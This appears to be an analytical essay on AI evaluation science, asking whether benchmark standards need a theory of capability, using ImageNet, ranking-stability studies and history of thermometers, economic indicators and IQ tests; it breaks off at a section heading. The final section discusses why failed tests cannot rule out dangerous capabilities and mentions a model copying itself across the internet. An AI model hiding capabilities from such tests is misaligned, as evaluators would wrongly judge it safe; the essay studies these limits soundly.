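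The authors replied that they too put understanding first. The post was mainly about building a scientific field, but the field's purpose was to understand models well enough to make better predictions that people could use. They said the post would have done more harm than good if readers took away only a need for standardized numbers.

After this reply the disagreement was mostly about emphasis. L Rudolf L still worried that researchers inspired by engineering might imitate its safety practices instead of following the scientific questions wherever they led. On this view, which standards are possible depends on what AI models turn out to be like, so the post's description of a mature field might include things that no amount of work on AI could deliver, such as a guarantee that a bad outcome will happen less than once in 10,000 normal uses. The authors thought such guarantees might be impossible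 but were worth attempting.

L Rudolf L is right that knowledge limits which standards people can justify. But institutions also affect what researchers learn, because they decide which studies get funded and which data get collected. L Rudolf L asks government bodies and large AI companies to fund this research, and asks researchers to find out early what lawmakers need. A field organized this way would probably produce different knowledge from one in which each laboratory chose its own questions.

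### The argument in premises

Neither side set out a formal argument, but a strict version of the claim that standards depend on science would run as follows:

1. A standard is only as good as the claims that it supports.
2. People can justify those claims only if they know what the test measures.
3. Standards must therefore wait until researchers have that knowledge.

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, comes close to this position. Perrier wants a formal theory of when a number represents a real relation between AI systems. For example, a capability scale should give system A at least as high a number as system B exactly when A is at least as capable as B. Without such a theory, Perrier argues, claims that one system is safer or better at reasoning rest on unvalidated measures, and regulators' oversight is "haphazard at best". Engineers' tools for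 calculating risk also need variables with known scale types, and AI scores mostly don't have them.

The first premise is acceptable if "claims" includes modest ones, such as the claim that one model outscored another under the same conditions.

The second premise is too general, because the knowledge people need depends on the claim they are making. They need a theory of capability, or a long record of successful predictions, to make claims about kinds of task that differ from those on the test. They need no such theory if they use a score only for tasks like the ones on the test, as the company that wants its emails sorted does. Perrier accepts that narrow measures often work well in their own domains, and that most people who measure things do not need the underlying mathematics.

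Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow without a further premise, either that people cannot improve a standard while using it or that an imperfect standard does more harm than none. Road safety is a counterexample to the first of these. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, describe how the car industry first blamed accidents on drivers and responded with driver education and licenses. Deaths kept rising, so attention moved to seat belts and to "crashworthiness", a property of the car itself. European rules later extended that idea to protecting pedestrians and cyclists. Regulators changed their definition of a safe car several times, and they enforced standards under the earlier definitions in the meantime.

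Whether an imperfect standard does more harm than none depends on how people use it. A crude rule for reporting results does much less damage than a threshold that exempts low-scoring models from further checks.

### Agreeing, interpreting and extending

Standards might depend on the science in three ways. People may need it to agree on a procedure, to interpret the result, or to extend the result to new models and settings.

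Parties need little science to agree on a procedure. The dispute over Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 arose because companies combined answers in different ways. They could have settled on a majority vote over 32 answers without knowing what MMLU measures. Research still helps them choose well, for instance by showing which formatting details affect scores and so must be the same for everyone, but much of that research already exists.

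Interpreting benchmark results requires knowing which conclusions they can support, as tests of AI agents show. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its outputs into actions. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) examined what could be concluded from the rankings on 22 agent benchmarks. They measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the choice of tasks or scaffolds introduces no error into the observed ranking. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of complete systems, each with its own fixed scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 when they used the same data to rank the underlying models.

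The reason is visible in their formula for the reliability of a ranking of models:

reliability = M / (M + T/n + S/k + R/(nk))

M is the variance from lasting differences between models. T is the variance that arises because some models suit some tasks, S is the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds, and R is the remaining variance. The evaluator uses n tasks and k scaffolds. Suppose M and S are both 1, T is 2 and R is 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, reliability is about 0.64. An unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to 0.67, because S/k would stay the same. With 50 tasks and ten scaffolds, reliability would be 0.87.

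On the real benchmarks, even adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by less than 0.1. If everyone agreed to use one scaffold, they would get stable results, but a regulator might be wrong to read those results as a ranking of models. Parties can agree on the procedure before they know whether its results rank models correctly, but they need to know that to interpret the results.

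The argument is strongest when someone wants to extend a result to a model or setting that nobody has tested. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why models do better on benchmarks than at useful work. Designers often choose tasks to distinguish new models from older ones rather than to compare models with people. They favor tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. These practices can all change from one generation of models to the next, so last year's relation between scores and useful work may not hold this year.

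Safety policies rely heavily on these results. Under an "if-then commitment", a developer promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain capability, so someone has to judge from tests what the model could do in the world. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, worries that current evaluation methods are not mature enough for this role. That worry is reasonable, and agreeing on a procedure does not ease it. Evaluators could all run the same test correctly and still have no reason to think the result applies to a chemical weapons attack.

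A track record can also be a reason to extend a result, even without a theory. If scores on one test have matched results elsewhere many times, that is some evidence that they will do so again, and machine learning has a long record to examine.

### What happened with ImageNet

For decades, machine learning researchers relied on benchmarks without much theory. Researchers justify a new method mainly by beating the previous best score, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls this the field's "iron rule". The phrase comes from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who wrote *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). In a summary of the book published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advised researchers to keep test questions locked away, but researchers put them on the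 internet and competed on the same questions for years. That should have fitted the models to the test and made progress an illusion.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked whether this had happened in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs, and its benchmark tests whether a program can name what is in a picture. They collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and roughly the same period as the originals, and had online workers label them under the original instructions. They did the same on a smaller scale for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes. Then they took image classifiers from a decade of research and tested them on both the old and new sets.

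Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83% to 72%. Yet the order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, the program that started the boom in deep learning, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place. A straight line described the relation on ImageNet well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Later models lost slightly less accuracy on the new photographs than earlier ones did. If models had become fitted to the old photographs, later models should have lost the most, because their designers had tuned them against the same test for longest. Chance could explain only about one point of the drop. The researchers concluded that the new photographs were a little harder, and they could recover the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest ones. They had followed a well-documented procedure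 but had not reproduced the original test's difficulty.

The record of image benchmarks counts against the claim that standards must wait for theory, at least when the purpose is to rank models. According to Hardt, rankings on CIFAR-10 largely agree with those on ImageNet, and ImageNet rankings carry over to many other image datasets. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, designing it to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

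The same record also shows the risk of fixed thresholds. The formula above predicts that two models scoring 70% and 80% on the old ImageNet test would score about 57.5% and 68.6% on the new one. Both would exceed a legal threshold of 65% on the old test, but only one would on the new test. A regulator who replaces leaked questions every year could have this problem. One solution is to set the threshold at a reference model's score instead of a fixed percentage, and to retest that model on each new set of questions. This works only if models keep their order from one set to the next.

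Researchers used ImageNet to find better methods, and if the benchmark misled them, they lost some time. Nobody used it to decide whether a product was safe to release, so its success is little evidence that benchmarks can support that decision.

### Whether rankings of language models hold

Hardt doubts that the stability of the ImageNet era extends to language models. Developers train these models on huge and mostly undisclosed collections of text, so evaluators do not know how well each model's training has prepared it for a test. In *Training on the Test Task*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) distinguish this preparation from cheating. Developers may legitimately use what they know about an evaluation when they train a model, much as a student practices old exam papers. But a model trained more heavily for the test can outscore a better model.

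Rankings hold fairly well when only the wording changes. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had a language model write five new versions of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 34 models. Most models scored lower on the new versions. The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so at least 95% of pairs kept their order.

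That result is partly due to the choice of models. Their average scores ranged from 87% down to 24%, about the score expected from random guessing, and rewording is unlikely to reverse a gap that large. Rankings are less stable when models' scores are closer together. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared 15 models on summaries of EU legal texts under three prompts. More specific prompts raised all the scores, and models in the middle of the table changed places while the top and bottom groups stayed apart. MÖVE's developers advise reading the rankings as broad tiers. Stability also depends on the type of test. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), rankings were stable under rewording on MMLU but less so on SQuAD, a reading test.

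Agreement is much lower between different benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings for every pair of benchmarks. The average tau was 0.52, so two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Even the two mathematics benchmarks agreed only slightly more than average.

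The researchers then gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it. Average agreement rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs of models, and it improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For mathematics it rose from 0.55 to 0.84. This is good evidence that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement. After the extra training, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation between models, up from 70%, so some apparent differences in what models are good at may be differences in what they have been trained for.

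Equal preparation is only a partial solution for regulators. The study's models had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, and evaluators need a developer's cooperation to train a model that is not public. Equal preparation also measures performance after extra training, while a company that buys a model to use as it is cares about its present performance, whatever the reason for it. Performance after extra training may be closer to what a regulator needs to know about a model that anyone can download and train further.

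Results for agents are similarly mixed. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites an analysis of six varied agent benchmarks in which rank correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. It also describes a contest whose planning results resemble those for ImageNet. Teams' rankings on public and private tests were correlated, but private scores were 11.3 points lower on average. The public scores were also bunched together, with 20 teams sharing only eight different scores.

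Which leading AI model ranks highest can depend on the subject tested. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's overall index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. If a regulator had used one of them as the reference model for a threshold, the other would have been above or below it depending on which benchmarks the regulator counted.

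Combining many tasks creates a further difficulty, which Hardt compares to the problem of designing a fair voting system. Suppose an overall ranking averages each model's place on three tasks. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads. Two weaker models then enter, and both beat A on the third task, where A falls from second place to fourth. A's average place drops to 2 while B's stays at about 1.7, so B now leads, although neither model has changed. Evaluators can avoid this reversal by averaging scores instead of places, but that brings back the problem of comparing percentage points from easy and hard tests.

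The record supports a weaker conclusion for language models than for ImageNet. A shared benchmark can sort language models into broad tiers without a theory of what it measures, but it can't reliably order the few leading models, which are usually the ones a law is about.

### Borrowing from older fields

Weidinger and colleagues want AI researchers to learn from safety engineering and measurement science. They draw three lessons from fields such as medicine and transport. Evaluators should measure what matters in real use, keep revising their measures, and build institutions that can pay for and enforce testing. In medicine, for example, doctors and patients report side effects after a drug goes on sale. Such reports helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccines sometimes caused heart inflammation, and health authorities changed their advice for the most affected group, males aged 12 to 17.

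A similar system for AI could improve the tests as well as catch harms. If users often misunderstood working code written by a model, evaluators could add a readability test. Such feedback is scarce. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system.

L Rudolf L's worry about imitation applies to some of these borrowings more than others. Incident reports are useful whatever AI models are like, because they record facts without assuming much about the causes. Numerical guarantees require much stronger assumptions. To claim with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 normal uses, an evaluator would need about 30,000 independent trials, representative of normal use, without a failure. Weidinger and colleagues themselves point out that developers deliberately leave the uses of generative AI open, so nobody can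 draw up a representative sample in advance.

The opposite danger is that AI researchers ignore older fields and repeat their work. In the *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), a group of evaluation researchers welcomed Apollo Research's post but warned against "reinventing the wheel". Hardy and colleagues drew practical guidance on evaluation spending from an older method, generalizability theory. Lee Cronbach and others had developed it in psychology by 1972 to separate real differences between people from the effects of test conditions. Applying it to AI agents, Hardy and colleagues found that spreading the same total number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the projected reliability of a general ranking of models from 0.44 to 0.75.

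## Measurements that were agreed before they were understood

Brewers used thermometers before physicists had a sound theory of heat. Governments published economic indicators while economists argued about what drove the economy, and schools adopted intelligence tests before psychologists could agree on what intelligence was. All three were useful without an established science behind them, but only thermometers led to a settled theory of the property they measured.

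### Thermometers before a theory of heat

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that thermometer makers each kept their own standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another". A shared scale needs fixed points, which are phenomena that always occur at the same temperature (*Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book of that name).

When the Royal Society set up a committee on thermometers in 1776, even the best ones differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water, which had seemed an obvious choice of fixed point, according to Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable*. Air pressure explained part of the difference. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, found another cause after he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air. The water then reached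 112.2°C before it boiled explosively. Experimenters eventually got a steadier fixed point from steam at standard pressure.

Two fixed points still left the temperatures in between unsettled. A maker could mark 0 where ice melts and 100 at the steam point, then divide the tube into 100 equal steps. Thermometers made in this way from different liquids agree at both ends but not in the middle, as these figures from the NYU notes show:

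| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Equal distances on the thermometer tube represent equal differences in temperature only if the liquid expands evenly, and testing that assumption is circular. The experimenter can see only the height of the liquid, Y, and needs a law, X = f(Y), to infer the temperature, X. Checking that law requires comparing heights with true temperatures, which only a trusted thermometer could supply. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, from the Greek word for law.

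Philosophers call the general difficulty the problem of coordination, the task of linking a quantity in a theory with a procedure for measuring it. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, gives the example of mass. Physicists need reliable measurements to test a theory of mass, but they need some theory of mass to know that the measurements are reliable. Ernst Mach concluded that there was no fact about which liquid expands most evenly when heated, because "equal differences of temperature" means nothing until people choose a standard liquid. Tal objects that such views neglect how much experimental work went into the choice.

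De Luc tried to break the circle by mixing water. If equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees go into an insulated vessel, the mixture should be at 50, and the best thermometer is the one that reads closest to that. His results, published in 1772, used a scale with 80 degrees between freezing and boiling. Where the calculation gave 40, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so mercury came closest. But the method assumes that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. John Dalton, who held a different theory of heat, thought the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy, who held another, thought they were cooler.

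Better theory was not yet available. Many scientists believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and in 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace used this idea to derive two formulas for a gas:

P = K₁ρ²c² and T = K₂ρc²

P is the pressure, T the temperature, ρ the density of the gas, c the amount of free caloric in each molecule, and K₁ and K₂ are constants. Dividing the first formula by the second gives P = (K₁/K₂)ρT. So at constant pressure, the volume of a gas rises in proportion to its temperature. This would make gas thermometers the correct ones, and they are in fact nearly correct, even though caloric does not exist.

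#### Regnault's test

In work published in 1847, the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault evaluated thermometers without relying on a theory of heat. He asked only whether thermometers of the same type still gave the same readings when they were built differently, a property called comparability.

Mercury thermometers disagreed with each other at high temperatures, because the glass expands as well as the mercury, and different kinds of glass expand differently. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354.0 and one made of crystal read 360.5. Air thermometers agreed much better. Regnault filled them with air at different densities, and their readings stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to 340 degrees. But the choice of gas did matter, as one thermometer filled with a different gas was almost 3 degrees off near 320.

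Regnault's test relies on the principle that a real property has only one value in a given situation. If two thermometers in the same bath disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because instruments can share a bias, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Regnault had therefore not shown that air expands evenly. The test could also have been inconclusive if two types of thermometer had each been self-consistent but disagreed with each other.

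#### Kelvin's scale and epistemic iteration

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, who had worked in Regnault's laboratory, wanted a scale that did not depend on any particular substance. In 1848 Thomson found a basis for one in Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, which relates the work an engine can do to quantities of heat and differences in temperature. By 1854 Kelvin was defining the ratio of two temperatures as the ratio of the heat that an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other:

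T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

An ideal engine that took in 1,000 joules of heat at the boiling point of water would give out about 732 joules of heat at the freezing point. The two absolute temperatures have the same ratio as the heats, 1.366, so if they are 100 degrees apart, water freezes about 273 degrees above absolute zero.

Nobody can build an ideal engine, so Kelvin and James Joule measured how the temperature of a gas changes when it passes through a porous plug, and used this to work out how far real gas thermometers depart from the absolute scale. They needed ordinary thermometers for these measurements. Kelvin's first calculations also used Regnault's data on steam, which relied on air thermometers.

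Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People accept an imperfect standard, do research with it, and then use the results to refine or correct it. The NYU notes illustrate this with a mixing experiment by Daniel Fahrenheit, in which the temperature of the vessel affects the result. Suppose an experimenter pours one part of water at 0 degrees and three parts at 100 into a vessel that absorbs as much heat as half a part of water. The correct result is 75, but if the vessel starts at 50, the mixture settles at 72.2. Repeating the experiment with the vessel warmed to 72.2 gives 74.7, and a third trial with the vessel at 74.7 gives 75.0.

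That sequence converges quickly, but iteration can also go wrong, especially when people extend a scale beyond the range in which they have tested it. In the 1780s the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, and linked this scale to Fahrenheit's. The combined scale put the melting point of cast iron near 18,000°F, roughly eight times the modern figure. Chang, quoted in the NYU notes, judged that each of the several methods Wedgwood's critics used was as poorly established as his, and that the main thing in their favor was that they agreed with each other.

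### Business cycles and "measurement without theory"

In the 1940s, economists argued about whether to measure first and explain later. *Measuring Business Cycles* (1946), by Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private American institute, defined a cycle as an expansion in many economic activities at about the same time, followed by a similarly general contraction, together lasting from more than a year to ten or twelve years. Burns and Mitchell wanted to observe past cycles as closely as possible before trying again to explain them.

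Burns and Mitchell located the low and high points of each data series, such as pig iron production, and divided each cycle into nine stages, from one trough through the peak to the next trough. They expressed every value as a percentage of the series' average over that cycle. If production stood at 80 at the first trough, 125 at the peak and 85 at the next trough, it rose by 45 and fell by 40, for a total amplitude of 85. They also dated a "reference cycle" by the points around which the turns of many series clustered. A series that usually turned before the others could serve as an early warning.

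In *Measurement Without Theory* (1947), Tjalling Koopmans attacked Burns and Mitchell's whole approach. He worked at the Cowles Commission, a research group that described the economy with systems of equations for the behavior of consumers and firms. His review compared Burns and Mitchell to Johannes Kepler, who found regularities in the motion of the planets that Isaac Newton later explained. Koopmans thought economists should find regularities and explain them at the same time.

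One of Koopmans's complaints was about how Burns and Mitchell chose their data. To study how cycles had changed over time, they used seven series, including railroad stock prices and orders for freight cars, and justified the choice in a few lines. Koopmans replied that researchers can't tell which series are relevant without some idea of what causes fluctuations and how they affect society. Wide swings in short-term interest rates, for example, may not matter much if employment stays steady.

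The more serious complaint was that such measurements could not guide policy. Suppose that at a price p, buyers of wheat want 100 − 2p units and farmers supply 10 + p. The market settles at a price of 30 and sales of 40. After a bad harvest, farmers supply 15 fewer units at every price, so the price rises to 35 and sales fall to 30. A record of only prices and sales would show sales falling by 10 when the price rises by 5. This happens to describe the buyers, because only supply has changed. In years when incomes change too, the recorded pattern describes neither buyers nor farmers, and it can't show what a tax on farmers would do. Koopmans therefore called a regularity without a known cause "an instrument of unknown reliability".

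Koopmans also argued that the method wasted information. Small random shocks add up over time and make each cycle different, so averages over a few cycles are unstable. A theory of how the shocks enter the economy would let statisticians learn more from the original monthly figures.

Rutledge Vining, a junior member of the NBER staff, replied in 1949 that Burns and Mitchell were looking for hypotheses, but Koopmans was judging them as if they were testing hypotheses. Vining also doubted that the motives of individuals could fully explain how an economy behaves as a whole. He added that Koopmans wanted researchers to build on equations for individual behavior but had no evidence that those equations were stable.

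#### What became of the indicators and the theory

Most economists came to accept the Cowles approach, and by the 1960s governments were using large models built from such equations. In the 1970s the models failed to predict that inflation and unemployment would rise together. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the models' equations described how people had behaved under earlier policies and would change when the policies did. So Koopmans's objection to the indicators also applied to the theoretical models, and Vining had been right to ask for evidence of stability. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott later agreed with Koopmans that theory is needed to choose which facts to report, but they defended reporting facts without a complete statistical model.

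The indicators are still in use. An NBER committee dates American recessions, and the Conference Board, a business research group, publishes an index of leading indicators that descends from the NBER's work. The index fell through most of 2022 and 2023 and signaled a recession that did not come, which is the kind of failure Koopmans was worried about.

National accounts also became a standard before people agreed on what they meant. Simon Kuznets of the NBER led the work on an official estimate of American national income. It went to the Senate in 1934 with a warning that such totals are a poor measure of a nation's welfare. Kuznets later wanted to leave out much military spending because he thought it did not make people better off. The Commerce Department included it, which suited wartime planners, who needed to know how much the economy could produce. The United Nations published an international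 standard in 1953 and has revised it several times. Governments now use gross domestic product (GDP) to plan budgets and judge how much debt they can carry, while economists still dispute how to count housework and banking. A detailed procedure lets people compare this year's output with last year's, but it does not settle whether people are better off.

### Intelligence tests

Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised the first widely used intelligence test in 1905 to identify French schoolchildren who needed special teaching. Time's *Education* describes a version with 54 questions, grouped by age. The highest group a child could pass determined the child's mental age. Psychologists later divided mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100, so an eight-year-old with a mental age of ten has an intelligence quotient (IQ) of 125.

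Testing spread quickly while definitions of intelligence multiplied. In the 1921 symposium *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, L. L. Thurstone defined intelligence partly as the capacity to hold back an instinctive reaction. *Can Intelligence Be Measured?* (McCullough, 1922) reported that other psychologists openly declined to define it. By then the British government had asked its advisers what use state schools could make of psychological tests, and the Consultative Committee (1924) published a report on the question.

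In 1923, the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring proposed a way to proceed without a definition. "Intelligence is what the tests test," he wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*. People often quote the line as an example of operationalism, but Boring meant it as a starting point that psychologists might extend through further observation, an idea close to Chang's epistemic iteration. He also warned against confusing the tested ability with the whole mind. Some competent army surgeons, for example, had scored low but were undoubtedly valuable to the army.

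#### A cause or a summary

Psychologists who wanted a deeper meaning looked for it in the correlations between tests. Charles Spearman had noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Spearman explained this by a common factor, g, that contributes to every score. If each test also has an independent component of its own, the correlation between tests i and j is

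r_ij = λ_i λ_j

where λ, the loading, is the correlation of a test with g. Four tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would have a correlation of 0.72 between the first two and 0.42 between the last two. Real results often came close to this kind of pattern, which Spearman took as evidence of a single mental energy.

In 1916 the educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the pattern can arise without any single cause. Suppose the mind has thousands of small, independent abilities, and four tests draw at random on 81%, 64%, 49% and 36% of them. The expected correlation between two tests is the square root of the product of their shares. For the first two this is √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72, and for the last two √(0.49 × 0.36) = 0.42, as before. The common factor in these data only summarizes how much the tests overlap.

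More tests of the same kind cannot settle the dispute, because both explanations predict the same correlations. Koopmans noticed that Burns and Mitchell's reference cycle depended on a similar assumption, that a single background movement lay behind many economic series. The factors that Kearns found in language models' scores raise the same question.

#### What the tests predicted, and the harm they did

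Intelligence tests proved useful for prediction even though psychologists still disputed what they measured. Bettina Roth and colleagues combined 240 samples in 2015 and found a correlation of 0.54 between test scores and school grades, after statistical corrections. For job performance, psychologists long accepted a correlation of 0.51, but in 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered it to 0.31 by changing how they corrected the data. Squaring 0.54 and 0.31 suggests that test scores account for about 29% of the variation in grades and 10% of the variation in job performance. The scores are therefore informative about a group, but predictions about any one person can be far off.

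The worst harm came from people who treated a low score as proof of a fixed, inherited defect. *Intelligence?*, a 1922 article, objected that IQ measured proficiency on a small, arbitrary set of tasks, and not necessarily intelligence. Boring agreed that nobody had shown intelligence was inherited, but still described it as largely predetermined by age five.

Many testers and officials were less careful. Binet had designed his test to find children who needed help, but in 1923 Carl Brigham used army test results to argue that some European "races" were more intelligent than others. He withdrew the conclusion in 1930, after Congress had restricted immigration from southern and eastern Europe. In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilize a young woman named Carrie Buck, partly on the evidence of a test that gave her a mental age of nine. American states sterilized more than 60,000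 people under laws like Virginia's. Crump Lab's *Intelligence Testing* describes mental testing as intertwined with the eugenics movement and harmful to marginalized groups.

### What made iteration work for temperature

Temperature had several advantages that the economy and the mind lacked, and AI evaluation has some of them.

| | Stable object | Independent instruments | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
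| Temperature | Yes | Many, based on different effects | Melting ice and steam |
| Business cycles | No, because policies and habits change | Many series, but from one economy | None |
| Intelligence | Partly | Many tests, with similar tasks | Population averages, which move |
| AI capability | Stored models are stable, but new models differ | Many benchmarks, with similar formats | Reference models |

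Scientists could not have made thermometers agree just by deciding that they should. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, argues that no convention can make repeated results converge unless nature is stable where people probe it. Chang judges progress by qualities such as consistency and precision instead of closeness to the truth, but Isaac thinks precise agreement between different methods reveals fixed points that exist whatever anyone believes.

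An AI model is in one respect better suited to measurement than boiling water, because anyone who has stored its weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the same model again in ten years. But evaluators mostly want to compare new models with old ones, and developers train the new ones differently, sometimes with the test in mind. Unlike a temperature standard based on boiling water, a benchmark can therefore change what it is later used to measure.

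Independent instruments matter because they are unlikely to share the same error. The physicist Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, an electrical thermocouple and alcohol thermometers, and all gave about −40°C. Isaac gives the example of Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Physicists calculated it from the jittering of tiny particles, the electric charge on drops of oil and the blue of the sky, and got similar values.

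AI researchers have many benchmarks, but the benchmarks are not very independent of one another. Most score short answers or code, so they may share a bias toward tasks that are easy to grade. Their rankings also agree only moderately, partly because developers prepare their models unequally. An uplift study or a trial on real office work would be a more independent check than another set of exam questions, just as Pouillet's thermocouple was a better check on an alcohol thermometer than a second alcohol thermometer.

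Epoch's two reference models are fixed points chosen by convention, like the melting point of ice at 0°C. It matters more that others can reproduce them. Laboratories could do that with a model whose weights are public if they also kept the software, prompts and settings the same, but not with a commercial model that its developer has withdrawn. Even a stored model would give misleading scores on a new benchmark if its training text contained the questions. Intelligence testers have a different problem, because they set a population's average score at 100 and the population changes. James Flynn found in 1984 that Americans had gained nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978 when measured against a constant standard.

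Evaluators could apply Regnault's test now, without a theory of capability, by having separate teams write versions of a benchmark to the same specification and checking whether the results agree. Recht and colleagues in effect did this for ImageNet and found that it could be used to rank models but not to set a fixed threshold. A regulator could require the same check before basing a legal duty on any benchmark, though writing every difficult question several times would be expensive.

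### Whether thermometry is a fair precedent

Weidinger and colleagues cite thermometers as a precedent for AI evaluation, since disagreements between readings led scientists to build better instruments and then to understand temperature better. An obvious objection is that people choose this example because it ended well. Koopmans admitted in his review that he had chosen Kepler as a case favorable to the empirical approach, and added that Newton had also needed Galileo's experiments. Phrenologists measured skulls carefully for decades and gained no comparable understanding. Evaluators can't judge from the thermometer's success alone how likely they are to succeed.

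Chang's account may also fit physical quantities better than human ones. Tal doubts that repeated refinement can settle what a well-being questionnaire should measure, because the answer depends partly on ethical judgments that vary with the context. Making every questionnaire uniform can also remove useful information. Some AI capabilities present a similar difficulty. Improving a multiple-choice test, for example, will not settle whether a good chemist must be able to plan experiments.

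These objections are good reasons not to expect AI benchmarks to lead to a theory of capability the way thermometers led to Kelvin's scale. They do not show that standards must wait for such a theory, because economic indicators and intelligence tests were useful for limited purposes without a comparable theory. Problems began when people relied on them to measure things they had not been shown to measure.

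The harm from mistakes made in the meantime also differs. A brewer whose temperature readings were two degrees off might spoil a batch of beer, but could buy a better thermometer the next year. Carrie Buck could not undo her sterilization when psychologists changed their minds about mental age. If a low score exempts a dangerous model from safety checks, the harm may likewise come before anyone can correct the test.

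## What tests can show a model cannot do

A rule that exempts low-scoring AI models from safety checks depends on the assumption that a model with a low score lacks the dangerous ability. Evaluators find it much harder to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one, because a single success can demonstrate the ability, while showing that the model lacks it requires ruling out every way it might succeed.

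A single genuine success proves that a model can break into a given network under at least one setup. The setup includes everything evaluators can vary, from the prompt to extra training. Without further assumptions, no finite number of failures can prove that the model would fail under every setup, because the next attempt could still succeed, perhaps with a setup nobody has thought of yet.

In symbols, let p(s) be the model's success rate under setup s. If evaluators test k setups, then

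max[p(s₁), p(s₂), …, p(s_k)] ≤ highest p(s) over all possible setups

The best result evaluators get from a model is a lower bound on its capability, meaning the most it could do. To get an upper bound, they have to assume a limit on how much better the model could do in a setup they haven't tested.

### Whether policy needs upper bounds

In a comment on Apollo Research's 2024 post on the science of evaluations, L Rudolf L questioned the emphasis on upper bounds, arguing that policymakers mainly need to find out quickly when a model really is dangerous, and that a demonstration is enough for that. A minister who has been shown that a model copied itself across the internet does not also need proof of what the model cannot do. On this view, it may be enough for now to get very good at finding alarming demonstrations quickly.

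Apollo's researchers replied that both kinds of claim matter and that better science would improve demonstrations too. They also predicted that people would misread tests that found nothing as a sign of safety, even if evaluators said that such results prove nothing. They thought this was especially likely when a company needed those results to release its model, and they wanted evaluators to deal with the problem from the start.

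L Rudolf L expected skilled teams to have a good chance of finding an alarming demonstration if a model was truly dangerous. How far a clean search should reassure anyone depends on that chance. Suppose an agency thinks a model is as likely to be dangerous as harmless, and its testers would find a demonstration in 90% of dangerous models. If they find nothing, the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 50% to

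(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

If the testers would find a demonstration in only half of dangerous models, the probability falls to 33%. A search that finds nothing is evidence of safety in both cases, but evaluators rarely know their detection rate. They could estimate it by hiding an ability in some models and counting how often the testers find it, though a planted ability may be easier to find than a natural one.

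L Rudolf L's approach suits a government that wants to know when to act, but it doesn't help a company decide whether to release a model in which its testers have found nothing. Under their safety policies, several companies make that decision partly by ruling capabilities out, so Apollo's researchers were right to worry about how people would use tests that found nothing.

### What 300 clean trials prove

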